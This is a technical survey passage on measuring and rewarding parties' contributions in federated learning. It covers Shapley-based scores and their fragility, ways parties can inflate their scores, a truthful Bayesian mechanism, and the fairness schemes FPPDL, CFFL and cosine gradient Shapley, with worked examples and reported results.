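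The paper's case for preferring ratios is weaker. It compares a party that improves a model from 10% to 20% with one that improves a model from 90% to 92%, and states that the ordinary Shapley value favours the second, but the first improvement is larger in absolute terms too, by 10 points to 2. In the paper's simulation with seven parties, both measures ranked the parties in the same order, and the ratio-based one gave the weaker parties somewhat more. But in the two-party example above, the ratio-based measure gives the stronger party almost four times as much as the weaker one (0.1875 against 0.05), while the ordinary Shapley value gives it less than one and a half times as much.

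### How stable are the scores?

All these examples assume that each group's value is known exactly. In practice, training is partly random, and the scores also depend on how the server combines the updates. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with five parties and repeated each experiment ten times. They scaled the parties' GTG-Shapley scores to add up to 1, so an equal share is 0.2.

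In one experiment, the parties had very different amounts of data and different mixtures of classes. The table gives the average scores for federated averaging and two variants: FedProx, which keeps each party's model close to the shared one, and FedNova, which corrects for differences in how much training the parties do.

| Party's share of the data | 51.1% | 18.5% | 14.0% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
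| Federated averaging | 0.187 | 0.201 | 0.195 | 0.219 | 0.198 |
| FedProx | 0.215 | 0.184 | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.206 |
| FedNova | 0.207 | 0.189 | 0.176 | 0.223 | 0.205 |

The main problem is that the scores barely distinguish the parties. The party with half of all the data scores lowest under federated averaging and highest under FedProx, but these differences are no larger than the variation between repetitions, which was about 0.02 to 0.03 for each score. A statistical test also detected no effect of the method on the scores in this setting.

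Pejo and colleagues interpret the narrow range as a sign that GTG-Shapley measures the quality of data rather than the quantity. Another of their experiments casts doubt on this. They gave five parties similar images but randomised a growing share of the labels, from none for the first party to all for the fifth, in steps of a quarter. Under federated averaging, the party with correct labels scored 0.203 and the party with entirely random labels scored 0.189. The highest score, 0.218, went to the party with three quarters of its labels randomised. A simpler score based on the direction of the updates ranked all five correctly. A scheme that gave better models to parties with higher GTG-Shapley scores would have rewarded these parties almost at random.

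One remedy is to average scores over many training runs. In *FEDRANDOM*, Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026) propose a server that picks one of five averaging rules at random in every round. They repeat the whole training process 30 times and average each party's scores. For comparison, they also average each party's scores from eight complete runs, each using a different standard rule. They test both methods in 324 scenarios, which combine four image collections, three degrees of unevenness between the parties, three amounts of local training and nine random starting points.

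The FedRandom scores varied less in 94% of the scenarios, and their average standard deviation was at least four times smaller. Part of this reduction comes from the design, because every FedRandom run mixes the same five rules and so resembles the others. The comparison, by contrast, also includes rules that treat updates very differently, such as Krum.

Stable scores can still be wrong. Geimer and colleagues report that FedRandom came closer to the true contributions in 85% of the scenarios, but they treat each party's share of the data as its true contribution. Their result therefore shows that a compute-intensive estimate moved closer to the simplest measure, which a server could calculate without any training. The improvement was also smaller than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, the distance to this baseline fell by more than a third in half of the scenarios,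 but in the paper's table of averages it fell that much in only 3 of 36 settings.

### Contribution to what?

Even a perfectly stable score depends on which quality of the model the parties want to improve. Nearly all schemes use accuracy or error. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, computed four scores for each party, based on what it contributed to four properties of the shared model:

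- **Accuracy:** the share of correct predictions.
- **Reliability:** the share of predictions that stay the same when random noise is added to the input.
- **Resilience:** the share of correct predictions that survive a deliberate attempt to change them with small alterations to the input.
- **Group fairness:** 1 minus the statistical parity difference between two groups.

The experiments used census records, small photographs and film reviews, with 4 or 20 parties and five repetitions. The photographs show no demographic groups, so Pejo turned 5% of the images in each class grey and treated the grey images as the group. The film reviews had no such group, and Pejo left out group fairness for the reviews.

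A party's GTG-Shapley score for accuracy was a poor guide to its scores for the other three properties. Pejo calculated 32 rank correlations between the accuracy scores and the others, and 21 were between −0.1 and 0.1. The remaining 11 all came from experiments with four parties and ranged from −0.39 to 0.31.

Some of this apparent independence may be noise, since most of the scores varied a lot and noisy scores correlate weakly even when the underlying contributions are related. But noise can't explain all of it, because the reliability and resilience scores had correlations above 0.5 with each other when four parties held different kinds of data. When 20 parties held different kinds of photographs, the leave-one-out scores for accuracy and resilience had a correlation of −0.55, so the parties that did most for accuracy tended to do least for resilience. If hospitals need a model that also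 works on blurred scans, rewarding accuracy alone could give the worst model to the hospital that did most to make it work on those scans.

### How a party can inflate its score

Once a score determines a reward, parties have a reason to manipulate it. The easiest way is to copy records, which raises a party's declared data size. Copying can also inflate two more sophisticated measures that *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* examines: volume, which measures how widely a party's inputs are spread, and information gain, which measures how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Neither falls when a party adds records, even duplicates. They also don't depend on the labels, so a party could submit false ones and get full credit.

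Testing on a validation set makes copying less useful, but a party that knows what is in the set can raise its score by leaving out records that don't resemble the validation examples. A party can also raise a score that compares the directions of updates by submitting only the most common class and holding back its rare cases, which may be what the other parties need.

A party can also raise its total Shapley value by registering under two identities. Suppose clinics A and C are really one clinic that registered twice with the same records. If it had registered once, its Shapley value would be 51 and B's would be 29. With two identities, it gets 27 for each, or 54 in total, and B's value drops to 26, even though the clinic added no records.

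A party with enough information can raise its contribution score without changing its data. In an experiment on census records, Pejo and colleagues let one of five parties see the validation set and the other parties' updates, and construct the update that would maximise its own score. The attacker's GTG-Shapley score rose by 236% on average over several rounds when the parties had similar data, and by 39% when their data differed. The attack required the entire validation set. It also improved the shared model, so Pejo and colleagues question whether it should count as an attack, although the other parties would lose part of their share.

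They also tried to lower a competitor's score. A party needed only 1% to 3% of the validation set to do this, but its own score always fell by more than its victim's, and repeated attacks visibly damaged the shared model.

### A hidden validation set

*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* presents a mechanism that makes honesty the best strategy. Its central idea is that a party can't tailor its data to a test it hasn't seen. The mechanism has four steps:

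1. The parties agree on a Bayesian model. Such a model starts with probabilities for the possible values of its parameters, updates them in light of the data, and gives its predictions as probabilities.
2. Each party submits one dataset to a trusted mediator, who holds a validation set that no party knows.
3. The mediator calculates how much each group's data increase the probability that the model assigns to the validation set.
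4. The mediator pays each party according to its Shapley value, or another semivalue with weight on every group size.

If D_C is the combined data of group C and T* is the validation set, the group's value is:

v(D_C) = log p(T* | D_C) − log p(T*)

Because the score is logarithmic, a party can't expect to gain by misreporting its data. Suppose its true data imply that a patient has a 70% probability of heart disease. If it submits those data, it expects an average log score of 0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3 = −0.61. If it instead submits several copies of each record, the model treats the copies as additional evidence, becomes overconfident and predicts 90%. The expected score falls to 0.7 × log 0.9 + 0.3 × log 0.1 = −0.76, because the log score heavily penalises confident predictions that are wrong. The expected score is highest when the model predicts the probability the party believes.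 Ordinary accuracy would not penalise the copies in this case, since the model predicts heart disease either way and is right 70% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to the Shapley value. A party's marginal contribution to a group is the group's value with the party's data minus its value without them. The party's submission affects only the first term, and honest data maximise the expected value of that term for every group. The Shapley value is an average of these marginal contributions with positive weights, so honest data also maximise the expected Shapley value.

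This argument holds only if a party can also trust the other data in the group, because otherwise it can't predict the validation set correctly. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning it is each party's best strategy as long as the others are honest. A party that suspects the others of lying might do better by trying to counteract their errors. The paper argues that parties would still settle on honesty, because no other equilibrium gives them a larger expected total and honesty is the easiest strategy to coordinate on.

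The proof also assumes that:

- all parties accept the same model, the same starting probabilities and the same description of how each party's data relate to the model;
- the validation set really follows the pattern that the model describes;
- no party submits data under several identities.

The last assumption excludes the double registration described above. The paper considers it realistic because a mediator can check business registrations.

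In the experiments, one of three parties either submitted its data honestly or cheated in one of five ways: it submitted only half of its data, added noise to the labels, submitted three copies of everything, added invented records with wrong labels, or added noise to the inputs. The main tests used three datasets, one synthetic, one with 990 records of heart patients, and one with 9,568 measurements from a power plant. On all three, the party got its highest average Shapley value when it was honest. The mechanism also corrected the earlier error with copied records, giving 0.049 to the party with 300 original records and 0.042 to the party with 250 copied ones.

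When the researchers added a lot of noise to the validation labels, parties that withheld data or added noise could score higher than honest parties, because their models made less confident predictions and lost less when a label was wrong. Capping the payment at 0.06 also weakened the mechanism, because a party that submitted three copies of its data then earned the maximum, the same as if it had submitted the data honestly.

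If the mediator has no validation set, it can set aside part of each party's data and test every party on the parts that came from the others. Honesty remains an equilibrium, provided that no party's reward depends on the test data it supplied. But the parties are no longer all tested on the same data, so the symmetry condition holds only in a weaker form, and two parties that contribute equally may get different rewards.

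The mechanism does not yet apply to most schemes in this field. The proof covers Bayesian models, while those schemes usually train ordinary neural networks by gradient descent. The mediator evaluates complete datasets instead of updates from many rounds of training, and the paper leaves federated learning to future work. The mechanism also pays parties in money. Rewarding them with models would bring back the cap, because no party can receive a model better than the best one the group can train.

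## How did the first fair scheme let parties trade gradients?

In the first scheme built around collaborative fairness, parties graded one another and used points to buy each other's gradients, without a mediator or a hidden validation set. Lyu, Yu and colleagues presented it as DPPDL in June 2019, in *Towards Fair and Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning with Blockchain*. By the final version, in May 2020, Lyu and colleagues had renamed the scheme FPPDL, for Fair and Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning, and retitled the paper *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models*.

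In FPPDL, a party earns one point for every gradient entry it sends to another party and spends one point for every entry it receives, so it has to send entries to keep buying them. Each party adds the entries it buys to its own model instead of a shared one, so parties that buy different entries end up with different models.

### How the parties grade one another

Before trading starts, each party needs to know how useful the others are likely to be. It can't look at their data, so it gives them a labelling test:

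1. The party trains a standalone model and a generator, which produces artificial samples that resemble its data.
2. It sends some of these samples, without labels, to every other party.
3. The others label the samples with their own standalone models and return the labels.
4. The party labels the samples too, finds the most common label for each one, and counts how often each of the others chose it.

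The grading party computes the fraction of samples on which each other party agrees with the majority. It then divides each fraction by the sum of the fractions to get that party's credibility, so the credibilities add up to 1. Suppose it sends out 60 samples, and the three other parties match the majority on 54, 48 and 30 of them. Their credibilities are 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23.

Each party reports any other party whose credibility is below a threshold, and a party that most parties report is removed. Lyu and colleagues set the threshold at two thirds of an equal share in their experiments. With three parties to grade, an equal share is 1/3 and the threshold is 0.222, so the party with 30 matches stays in. With 29 matches, its credibility would be 0.221 and it would be reported. A free-rider that guesses among ten digits matches the majority on about 6 of 60 samples, so its credibility is far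 below the threshold.

The artificial samples come from a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces imitations, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real examples. Only the discriminator is trained on the real data, so adding noise to its training protects everything the generator produces. Lyu and colleagues set a privacy loss limit of ε = 4 and allowed a 1 in 100,000 probability of exceeding it.

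A party with 600 images has too few to train such a generator under this much noise. Lyu and colleagues therefore expanded each party's data to 100 times its size by rotating and shifting the images slightly. This weakens the guarantee if, as their description suggests, they counted the resulting 60,000 images as separate records. Removing one original image would then remove 100 records, and the privacy bound for that change is ε = 400, which is too loose to offer meaningful protection. Differential privacy does not protect the labels that parties return.

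A party's sharing level is the number of samples it releases divided by the number of real examples it holds. A party with 600 images that releases 60 samples has a sharing level of 0.1, and in the trading stage it will release at most a tenth of its gradient entries to any one buyer. Releasing extra samples does not weaken differential privacy, because the trained generator does not use the real data again. The drawback of a high sharing level is that the party later has to release more of its gradients.

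### Points and purchases

Each party starts with a balance that depends on its sharing level:

points = sharing level × number of parameters × (n − 1)

This is just enough to buy the same fraction of a gradient from each of the other n − 1 parties. In every round, a party sets a budget within its balance and divides it among the others according to their credibility. Each seller supplies what the buyer requests, up to the seller's own limit:

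entries bought = min(seller's credibility × buyer's budget, seller's sharing level × size of seller's gradient)

The seller sends the largest entries of its gradient first. The buyer adds them to its parameters, along with its own full gradient.

The parties repeat the labelling test after every round of training, using their current models. A seller's updated credibility is 0.2 times the old value plus 0.8 times the new one, so a good record offers little protection. If a party with a credibility of 0.33 scores 0.15 in the next test, its credibility drops to 0.19, which is below the threshold in a group of four.

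The first test uses a standalone model, which reflects only a party's own data, while the repeated test uses the party's current model, which also reflects gradients bought from others. A party can therefore raise its credibility partly through the gradients it has bought.

### One round with four parties

Suppose four parties train models with 1,000 parameters and have sharing levels of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Each party assigns an equal credibility of 1/3 to each of the other three and is willing to spend its whole balance. The table shows what they receive. Lyu and colleagues used these sharing levels in one of their tests, but did not publish this calculation, which follows from their rules.

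| Buyer's sharing level | Points | Request to each seller | From 0.1 | From 0.2 | From 0.3 | From 0.4 | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 100 | – | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 600 | 200 | 100 | – | 200 | 200 | 500 |
| 0.3 | 900 | 300 | 100 | 200 | – | 300 | 600 |
| 0.4 | 1,200 | 400 | 100 | 200 | 300 | – | 600 |

The party that shares most receives no more than the party that shares second most. It has enough points to request 400 entries from each of the others, but they release at most 100, 200 and 300, so it receives 600 in total. It would still receive 600 if it raised its sharing level from 0.4 to 1. In this example, every pair of parties exchanges equal numbers of entries, so each party ends the round with the balance it started with, and the top sharer always has 600 points it can't spend.

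Better data would not help the top sharer in this round either. If the other three parties gave it a credibility of 0.4 and one another 0.3, they would buy more from it, and the party with a sharing level of 0.3 would receive 660 entries. The top sharer would earn more points but still receive 600 entries, because its partners already supply everything they are willing to release.

Lyu and colleagues' *How to Democratise and Protect AI* presents the successor to FPPDL, which adds a mechanism for filling unmet requests. In the original example, if the mechanism drew freely on sellers with spare entries, the parties with sharing levels of 0.2 and 0.3 would receive 600 and 700 entries, and the party with a sharing level of 0.4 would stay at 600.

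The number of entries is only a rough guide to final accuracy, which also depends on a party's own data and the quality of the entries it buys. But the example is a problem for collaborative fairness because these parties' contributions differ mainly in sharing level. Shi and colleagues describe each party's improvement under FPPDL as proportional to its contribution, but the trading rules don't guarantee this. They also point out that schemes of this kind can't produce a model with a chosen level of performance. FPPDL controls how many entries a party can buy but doesn't set the resulting accuracy.

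### When only the data differ

If all parties have the same sharing level, they start with the same number of points, and a party's credibility affects what it receives only after a delay. Suppose four parties, three with good data and one with poor data, each have a sharing level of 0.1 and 300 points. Each party with good data gives a credibility of 0.25 to the one with poor data and 0.375 to each of the other two. The party with poor data rates the other three equally.

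In the first round, the poor party receives the most entries even though it has the worst data. It requests and receives 100 from each of the others, or 300 in total. Each good party requests only 75 from the poor one and can get at most 100 from each of the other two, for a total of at most 275.

The penalty takes effect in the second round. The poor party has spent 300 points and earned 225, so it can buy only 225 entries, while each good party receives about 281. If the credibilities stay the same and everyone keeps spending as much as possible, the poor party eventually receives 240 entries per round and each good party 280.

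This gap is modest and concerns only the gradients that parties buy. A party with poor data also trains on its own data in every round, so its low final accuracy is weak evidence that the points worked.

### The ledger and the encryption

The parties keep their accounts on a blockchain. Its first block lists each party's starting points, artificial samples and public key. To buy gradients, a party records a signed request, and the computers that maintain the blockchain check the signature and the balance. The seller then places the encrypted gradient in public storage and records its hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can use to check the file. The points move to the seller automatically. If a buyer falsely denies receiving the gradient, the seller can reveal the unencrypted version as proof, and the buyer pays a fine out of a deposit.

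Because every party can read the ledger and the storage, Lyu and colleagues encrypt each gradient in three layers:

- The first layer adds a secret number to each entry. The parties' secret numbers add up to zero, so a buyer can recover the sum of all the gradients it has bought but no individual gradient.
- The second layer encrypts the result with a fresh key, using a method that is fast for long messages.
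- The third layer encrypts that key with the buyer's public key, so only the buyer can open the message.

The first layer uses arithmetic with remainders. Suppose all calculations keep only the remainder after dividing by 100, and three parties have the secret numbers 20, 30 and 50, which add up to 100 and so count as zero. The second and third parties want to send the entries 7 and 5 to the first. They send 7 + 30 = 37 and 5 + 50 = 55. The first party adds these to its own secret number, 20, and gets 112, which leaves 12. This is the sum of 7 and 5, but the first party can't tell which entry came from which party.

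This encryption loses almost no accuracy, unlike adding noise to the gradients. But the secret numbers have to come from a trusted dealer or a separate cryptographic protocol, and the parties need a new set each time. If they use a dealer, they have to trust a third party, which the scheme was meant to avoid. If they expel someone, the remaining parties have to repeat the setup.

Encryption also means that selective sharing no longer shortens messages. For the sums to be correct, a seller replaces every entry it withholds with a zero and encrypts the full list, so releasing a tenth of the gradient takes as long a message as releasing all of it. With 50 parties, each sends up to 49 such messages per round, for a total of up to 2,450. For this reason, Lyu and colleagues recommend the scheme for small groups of businesses.

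Since a buyer sees only the sum of the gradients, it can't tell which sellers' gradients helped. FPPDL therefore rewards sellers for the number of entries and measures quality indirectly, through the labelling test. Its successor replaces the encryption with noise, so a buyer can see each gradient and measure how its model's accuracy changes without it.

### The experiments

Lyu and colleagues tested FPPDL on MNIST and SVHN with 4, 15, 30 and 50 parties. They used a simple fully connected network and a convolutional one, which looks for local patterns and usually handles images better. In the first setting, the parties had equal amounts of data and a sharing level of 0.1. In the second, the sharing levels varied between 0.1 and 0.5. In the third, the sharing level was again 0.1, but the amounts of data varied. All parties started from the same parameter values and trained alone for ten epochs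 before trading.

Fairness scores were high for small groups and lower for large ones. On MNIST, with a convolutional network and varied amounts of data, the score fell from 0.98 with 4 parties to 0.72 with 50. The paper's first version, which measured contribution by amount of data instead of standalone accuracy, reported 0.92 and 0.72 for the same tests. Its scores across both image sets, both networks and both kinds of variation ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 with 4 parties and from 0.57 to 0.75 with 50.

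The decline probably occurs because each party in a large group can buy gradients from up to 49 others. Its own data then matter less, the final models become more alike, and random differences between them affect the correlation more.

For comparison, the distributed scheme, in which parties exchanged a tenth of their gradients through a server, scored between −0.97 and 0.38. These scores partly reflect the order in which the parties took turns. Lyu and colleagues note that the last party to download gains much more information than the earlier ones.

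The table shows accuracies in per cent. The standalone column is for parties with equal amounts of data, and the FPPDL column gives the range across the three settings.

| Images and network | Parties | Standalone | FPPDL | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 4 | 93.81 | 95.23–95.93 | 96.25 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50 | 94.05 | 98.07–98.22 | 98.83 |
| MNIST, simple | 4 | 87.39 | 90.13–91.92 | 91.67 |
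| MNIST, simple | 50 | 88.80 | 95.21–96.23 | 97.35 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 4 | 80.24 | 89.53–90.07 | 91.78 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 50 | 81.60 | 94.83–95.18 | 96.19 |
| SVHN, simple | 4 | 57.85 | 73.74–74.57 | 78.34 |
| SVHN, simple | 50 | 59.18 | 86.34–86.57 | 89.21 |

FPPDL was much more accurate than standalone training, especially on SVHN. The improvement was somewhat smaller when parties had different amounts of data, because the best standalone model was then more accurate. On MNIST with 50 parties and a convolutional network, the best standalone model reached 95.45%, compared with 94.05% when the amounts were equal.

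Lyu and colleagues state that FPPDL comes within 2% of both centralised and distributed training. This holds for centralised training in every test, but on SVHN with the simple network, the gap to distributed training was more than two percentage points in all settings and for every number of parties. With 4 parties and equal data, FPPDL reached 73.74% accuracy and distributed training 78.34%. The gap also exceeded two points for the convolutional network on SVHN with 30 parties, where FPPDL reached 92.74% and distributed training 95.75%.

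A more serious limitation is that the FPPDL figures cover only the best party, at its best point in 100 rounds. They show that a top contributor loses little accuracy compared with the distributed scheme, but not how much accuracy the other parties gained, which matters a great deal in a scheme designed to give some parties worse models. Lyu and colleagues did plot individual parties' progress for MNIST with 4 and 15 parties and a convolutional network. Every party ended up with a better model than it would have had alone, although training was less stable for those with weaker standalone models. The plots don't cover SVHN or the larger groups.

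They also varied the expulsion threshold in groups of four honest parties, with and without a fifth, malicious party. Fairness and accuracy stayed fairly high for thresholds between one third and two thirds of an equal share. A lower threshold let the malicious party stay. Setting the threshold at a full equal share ended the collaboration within five rounds, as expected, since at least one party is always below average unless all credibilities are identical.

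### When the majority is a poor judge

The labelling test assumes that the majority is usually right and that parties who disagree with it have little to contribute. This is plausible for the IID data in the experiments, but it can fail when an honest party has unusual data.

Suppose three parties have images of the digits 0 to 4 and a fourth has only 5 to 9. The fourth party's model was trained without any 2s, so it will label a 2 as a 7 or another digit from 5 to 9. It therefore disagrees with the majority on nearly all the samples from the other three parties, and they expel the fourth party even though it has the only examples of half the digits.

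Lyu and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment with the successor scheme, which begins with the same labelling test. They treated the party with the digits 5 to 9 as an attacker trying to reconstruct the others' images, and reported that the scheme usually excluded it at the first stage. But the test only detects unusual labels, so it cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest party with the same images, which would give the same kind of answers.

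The 2019 paper anticipates this objection and argues that if a party's data are completely different from everyone else's, the others are unlikely to gain much from its gradients, so it is reasonable to give it low credibility. The successor paper accepts that the others may even isolate a party that follows the protocol honestly, if its data are limited or totally different from the majority's.

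The reply has some merit, because gradients from very different data can pull a model in conflicting directions. But using similarity to measure usefulness contradicts another part of the 2019 paper, where Lyu and colleagues argue that two parties benefit from each other only if their data differ but overlap to some degree, and that parties with almost identical data should avoid trading. Under the labelling test, however, parties with identical data tend to give the same labels, so if they are in the majority, they give each other high credibility and buy more from each other.

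A party with broader data than the others would stay in the scheme but get no credit for its additional knowledge. Suppose three parties know only the digits 0 to 4 and a fourth knows all ten. The fourth labels the others' samples correctly and keeps its credibility. When it sends out an artificial 7, the other three can only mislabel it. If two of them give the same wrong answer, that answer becomes the majority label and those two gain credibility.

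Other schemes have similar problems. *Fairness in Federated Learning* argues that rewarding contribution can penalise parties with noisy or underrepresented data simply because those data differ from the majority's. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues showing that, like Krum, some other defences against malicious updates are biased against rare data. Replacing the labelling test with a different measure may not solve the problem either. According to *Towards Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning Under Imbalanced Covariate Shift*, a recent scheme that gives parties smaller or larger parts of a model can still underrepresent good data that follow an unusual pattern.

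### The assumption of honest parties

FPPDL can catch a free-rider that returns random labels, but a more careful cheat can avoid detection by labelling the samples honestly, earning high credibility, and then selling random gradients. The ledger records that it delivered something, and the buyers see only sums. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their design may not withstand parties that break the rules in arbitrary ways, including this one. They justify the design on the grounds that its intended users are businesses, which are legally liable for what they do.

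They add that such a cheat is unlikely to obtain a reasonable model itself, but the trading rules do not ensure this. A party can calculate its true gradient for its own use, send the others noise, and spend the points it earns on honest gradients from them. The noise would damage the other parties' models, so the gradients it buys would get worse over time, but the rules don't stop it from benefiting in the meantime.

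Legal liability also deters less when nobody can prove who cheated. As a possible defence, Lyu and colleagues suggest that each party test the combined gradients on data it has set aside, and that the system stop if most parties report poor results. This would limit the damage but end the collaboration for everyone without identifying the party responsible.

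## How can a server give each party a model of different quality?

A central server has more control over the parties' models than FPPDL's trading rules do, because it receives every update and controls what each party gets back. Since 2020, researchers have tried sending some parties fewer entries of the combined update, updates from fewer of the other parties, or a smaller part of the neural network.

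### Fewer entries of the combined update

Lyu and colleagues took the first approach in 2020 with a scheme called Collaborative Fair Federated Learning (CFFL). The server has a validation set and keeps a reputation for each party. One round runs as follows:

1. Each party trains on its own data and uploads its gradient, or only the largest tenth of the entries.
2. The server adds each upload to a model and measures that model's accuracy on the validation set.
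3. It divides each party's accuracy by the sum of all the accuracies to get a share x, and gives the party a score of sinh(5x).
4. It averages this score with the party's previous reputation and rescales all reputations so that they add up to 1. It expels parties whose reputation is below a threshold.
5. It sends each party the largest entries of the combined gradient, and the party adds them to its own.

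If the parties hold different amounts of data, the number of entries is:

entries received = (reputation / highest reputation) × (party's examples / largest party's examples) × size of gradient

If they hold different numbers of classes, the second fraction compares classes instead.

The hyperbolic sine, sinh, barely widens the gaps between reputations, although that is its purpose. Suppose 20 parties have an average validation accuracy of 80%, the best has 90% and a weak one has 70%. Then 5x is 0.28 for the best party and 0.22 for the weak one, and sinh is almost a straight line in this range. The weak party's reputation is 77% of the best party's, compared with 78% without sinh.

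The second fraction matters much more. If the weak party has 300 examples and the best has 1,200, the weak party receives 19% of the entries instead of 77%. Its grade depends mainly on how much data it declares, which it can overstate.

The threshold can also fail to expel a free-rider. Lyu and colleagues added a free-rider that uploaded random values, and report that the server always expelled it early. This is plausible for classifying ten digits, where guessing is right 10% of the time. But they also used census records split evenly between two income groups, where guessing is right half the time. If four honest parties reach 82% accuracy and a free-rider 50%, the free-rider's reputation settles at about 0.12. That is above the five-party threshold of 0.067, so the server would keep the free-rider.

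The best party got a less accurate model from CFFL than from federated averaging. With 20 parties on MNIST, its accuracy was 90.64% when it trained alone, 93.25% under CFFL and 96.26% under federated averaging, so CFFL gave it less than half of the possible improvement. With five parties on the census records, the best party gained only 0.03 percentage points over training alone. When the parties first trained alone for five epochs, the best party ended at 81.89%, just below its standalone accuracy of 81.93%, although Lyu and colleagues state that CFFL always does better than standalone training.

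Xu and Lyu removed the validation set in the successor, Robust and Fair Federated Learning (RFFL). Their server compares the direction of each party's gradient with that of the combined gradient, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. A party's reputation determines both its weight in the combined gradient and how many entries it receives, so overstating its data no longer helps. Reputations also change more slowly, because the old value counts for 95% of the new one instead of half. Xu and Lyu report that RFFL withstood parties that labelled every 1 as a 7, parties that distorted their gradients, and free-riders, in tests with up to 11 attackers for every 10 honest parties.

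### The cosine gradient Shapley value

Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, gave this approach a basis in game theory. They define the value of a group as the cosine similarity between its combined update and the combined update of all parties. A party's contribution is its Shapley value under this definition, the cosine gradient Shapley value. Because the exact value depends on every possible group, the server uses an approximation:

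φ_i ≈ ψ_i = cos(u_i, u_N)

Here u_i is party i's update, scaled to a fixed length Γ, and u_N is the weighted sum of all the updates. The server then smooths the result with a moving average:

r_i(new) = α × r_i(old) + (1 − α) × ψ_i

Xu and colleagues set α to 0.95. The server rescales the values of r so that they add up to 1, and uses them as the weights in the next combined update. They also determine how many of the D entries each party receives:

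q_i = D × tanh(β r_i) / max_j tanh(β r_j), rounded down

For party i, the server keeps the q_i largest entries of the combined update and sets the rest to zero (sparsification). The party with the highest r receives the complete update.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises almost linearly at first, then levels off at 1. A large β therefore brings every party close to the maximum, and an infinite β gives everyone the same update, as in ordinary federated learning. Xu and colleagues call β the degree of altruism.

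In one experiment, five parties each had 600 digit images, and some of the labels of three parties were randomised. The table shows what share of the entries the server removed. The last three columns give the shares calculated by applying the rule to the average similarities. These differ from the measured shares because the scores changed from round to round.

| Randomised labels | Average similarity ψ | Removed in the experiment (β = 1) | Rule, β = 1 | Rule, β = 2 | Rule, β = 10 |
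|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.194 | 34.9% | 41.8% | 37.8% | 3.8% |
| 40% | 0.088 | 67.6% | 73.3% | 70.7% | 29.2% |
| 60% | 0.043 | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.6% | 59.4% |
| None | 0.331 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| None | 0.342 | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scheme ranked the parties correctly. Parties with more randomised labels received fewer entries, ended up further from the server's model and had a higher training loss.

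The altruism parameter β has little effect between 1 and 2, the range that Xu and colleagues tested. In larger groups, each r is smaller, so tanh is even closer to a straight line. When parties held different numbers of digits, raising β from 1 to 2 increased average accuracy from 72% to 79% with five parties but lowered it from 74% to 73% with ten. Treating weak parties much more generously would require a far larger β.

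Sparsification can also be a mild penalty, because the server removes the smallest entries first, and Shokri and Shmatikov's experiments on digits suggest that these matter little. Xu and colleagues' results for parties with different amounts of data are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 with ten parties, the average accuracy was 43% and the best was 49% when the parties trained alone, compared with 60% and 62% after they collaborated.

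### When similar parties outvote a different one

Like other comparisons between updates, the cosine score disadvantages a party with rare data. Suppose that clinics A and C from the earlier example, which hold the same records, send identical updates and that B's update is perpendicular to theirs. With equal weights, A and C each have a similarity of 0.89 and B has 0.45. The exact Shapley values are 0.40 for A and C and 0.20 for B, so the approximation does not cause B's disadvantage. The accuracy-based Shapley values of the three clinics, by contrast, were almost equal.

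The gap then grows because B's low score reduces its weight, which moves the combined update further from B's direction and lowers B's similarity again in the next round. Without smoothing, B's weight relative to A's would halve every round as long as the directions stayed the same. Smoothing slows this down, but B's weight still approaches zero.

Real updates are rarely perpendicular, so the effect is usually weaker. In a three-party test by Xu and colleagues, the party whose data covered the most classes started with a low score, but it soon recovered.

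A free-rider could also exploit the score by returning the update it received in the previous round. If successive updates point in similar directions, this would earn a good score without any training. Submitting random numbers would score close to zero, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any other when there are many parameters. Xu and colleagues assume that parties are honest and leave adversaries to future work.

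### What the theorems require

Xu and colleagues prove two results. The first is that the approximation's error, after scaling, is at most I × Γ². I is chosen so that the inner product of each party's update with the combined update is at least 1/I in size. Neither update is longer than Γ, so the inner product can't exceed Γ², which means I × Γ² is never below 1. The Shapley values of all the parties add up to 1, so the bound allows an error at least as large as their total. The approximation may still work well, since in a simulation with random vectors it came closer to the exact values than a common sampling method did.

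The second result is the fairness guarantee. It says that one party's training loss will be no higher than another's if four conditions hold:

- The first party's r is at least as high.
- Its model was already closer to the server's in the previous round, by at least twice the length of the update it now receives.
- The server's model is near a point where the loss is flat.
- The loss function is L-smooth and μ-strongly convex, with L ≤ μ.

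The last condition, which Xu and colleagues state in the appendix, is very restrictive. L-smooth means that the curvature of the loss is never above L, and μ-strongly convex means that it is never below μ. Both can hold with L ≤ μ only if L equals μ, so the loss must have the same curvature at every point and in every direction, which is not true of a neural network's loss. The second condition also assumes much of the conclusion, since it requires the weaker party to be well behind already. The case for the scheme therefore rests on experiments.

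### Does the best party lose accuracy?

Xu and colleagues found that it gains. The table shows the average accuracy they reported for ten parties with β = 1, with the best party's accuracy in brackets.

| Images and division | Standalone | Federated averaging | Cosine gradient Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, equal data | 91% (91%) | 93% (94%) | 96% (97%) |
| MNIST, different amounts | 88% (92%) | 92% (94%) | 94% (95%) |
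| MNIST, different classes | 53% (92%) | 53% (93%) | 74% (95%) |
| CIFAR-10, equal data | 46% (47%) | 48% (48%) | 61% (62%) |
| CIFAR-10, different amounts | 43% (49%) | 47% (50%) | 60% (62%) |
| CIFAR-10, different classes | 31% (44%) | 32% (47%) | 35% (54%) |

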